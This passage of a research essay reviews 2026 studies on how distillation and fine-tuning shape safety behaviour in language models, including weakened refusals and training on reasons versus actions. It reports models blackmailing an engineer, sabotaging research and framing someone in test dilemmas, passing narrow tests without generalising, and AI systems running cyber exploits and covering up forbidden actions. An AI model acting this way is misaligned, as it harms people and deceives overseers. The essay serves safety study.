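Training on reasoning may have little to do with why distillation weakens refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students that learned from a teacher's replies to harmless requests became more willing to comply with harmful ones, and the format of the requests made the problem worse. The experiments used LoRA with no special training in reasoning, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to weaken refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that even training students on a safer teacher's responses to prevent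 jailbreaks made them less safe.

Old behaviour sometimes survives training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined student models trained on a teacher's written reasoning about safety. The students were still less safe than the teacher, and the paper traces much of their unsafe behaviour to the models they were before that training. Sampling several replies and rejecting those that resembled the earlier model's made the students safer. Similarly, Hardwick's participants had learned the new key but still pressed the old one when they had to hurry.

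The damage can also be repaired. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had models write their own safety reasoning, then trained them on a filtered set of it. Safety improved substantially, and the models reasoned about as well as before. They argue that training a model on its own acceptable replies changes its existing behaviour the least, whereas a different teacher's replies change it more. If so, distilling a model's own reasoning is less risky than copying a stronger model's, though developers would still have to test for lost refusals.

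### Reasons and actions in training data

The remaining premise is that correct answers determine what a model will pursue elsewhere. The booking assistant shows why this might be false. In nearly every training example, the 6 a.m. train was both the cheapest and the earliest, so the assistant's bookings fit the goals of saving money and arriving early almost equally well. The written reasoning included fares, which would have distinguished the two goals, but distillation removed that reasoning.

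Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the same ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models first on documents about how an AI should behave and why, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples generalised to different values depending on which documents they were trained on first, so the examples alone did not determine the values.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on actions with training on reasons more directly. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model has an assignment and an unethical way to accomplish it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from Anthropic, took the unethical option 22% of the time. Further training changed that:

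| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on tens of millions of tokens of good conduct in nearly the same situations as the test made only a modest difference, but adding reasons made a large one. Training on advice worked as well as the biggest set of dilemmas with a small fraction of the text, even though in the advice data a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which matters because a model can learn to pass tests like these dilemmas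 without improving elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues got the discussions of ethics by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote, then removing those instructions before training. The cheating experiment used the same method with the opposite aim. In both cases, the training data contained only acceptable actions, and the model's later behaviour moved towards the removed instructions.

"Reasons" here means the explanation a user would see, because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the models' private reasoning. Their results therefore don't show what happens when someone trains a model to reason about ethics and then deletes the reasoning. They do suggest that training on bare actions transmits much less, and distillation into direct answers leaves little besides those actions. Something other than the reasons may also have helped. For the advice data, the most important step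 was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in many ways. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since cutting each dataset to 8,000 conversations gave similar results.

A model that does well on one family of tests may still misbehave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on dilemmas like those in the tests, but misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents could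 have many causes, so they are weaker evidence about how far any one kind of training carries over. OpenAI points out that developers can't train a model for every situation it will meet, and that much of the evidence for broad generalisation concerns bad behaviour spreading from a narrow source.

The narrowness may arise because training attaches good behaviour to a particular character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. The model may have treated the other AIs as characters in a science fiction plot. If the persona account is right, training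 could change what a model pursues by shifting which character it simulates, without compiling any reasoning.

To isolate compilation, researchers could train one model to work through such dilemmas in writing, remove the written steps in stages as Tsilivis and colleagues did with running totals, and test after each stage whether the model's answers still change when the stakes do. A second model would train on the same questions and answers without the written steps at any point. If only the first model stopped responding to changed stakes, compilation would be the likely cause. If both models stopped, training on the answers would be enough to explain the result.

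Reading the model's written reasoning would be a poor substitute for this experiment. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a check missing from the written reasoning may still happen inside the model, or may be gone.
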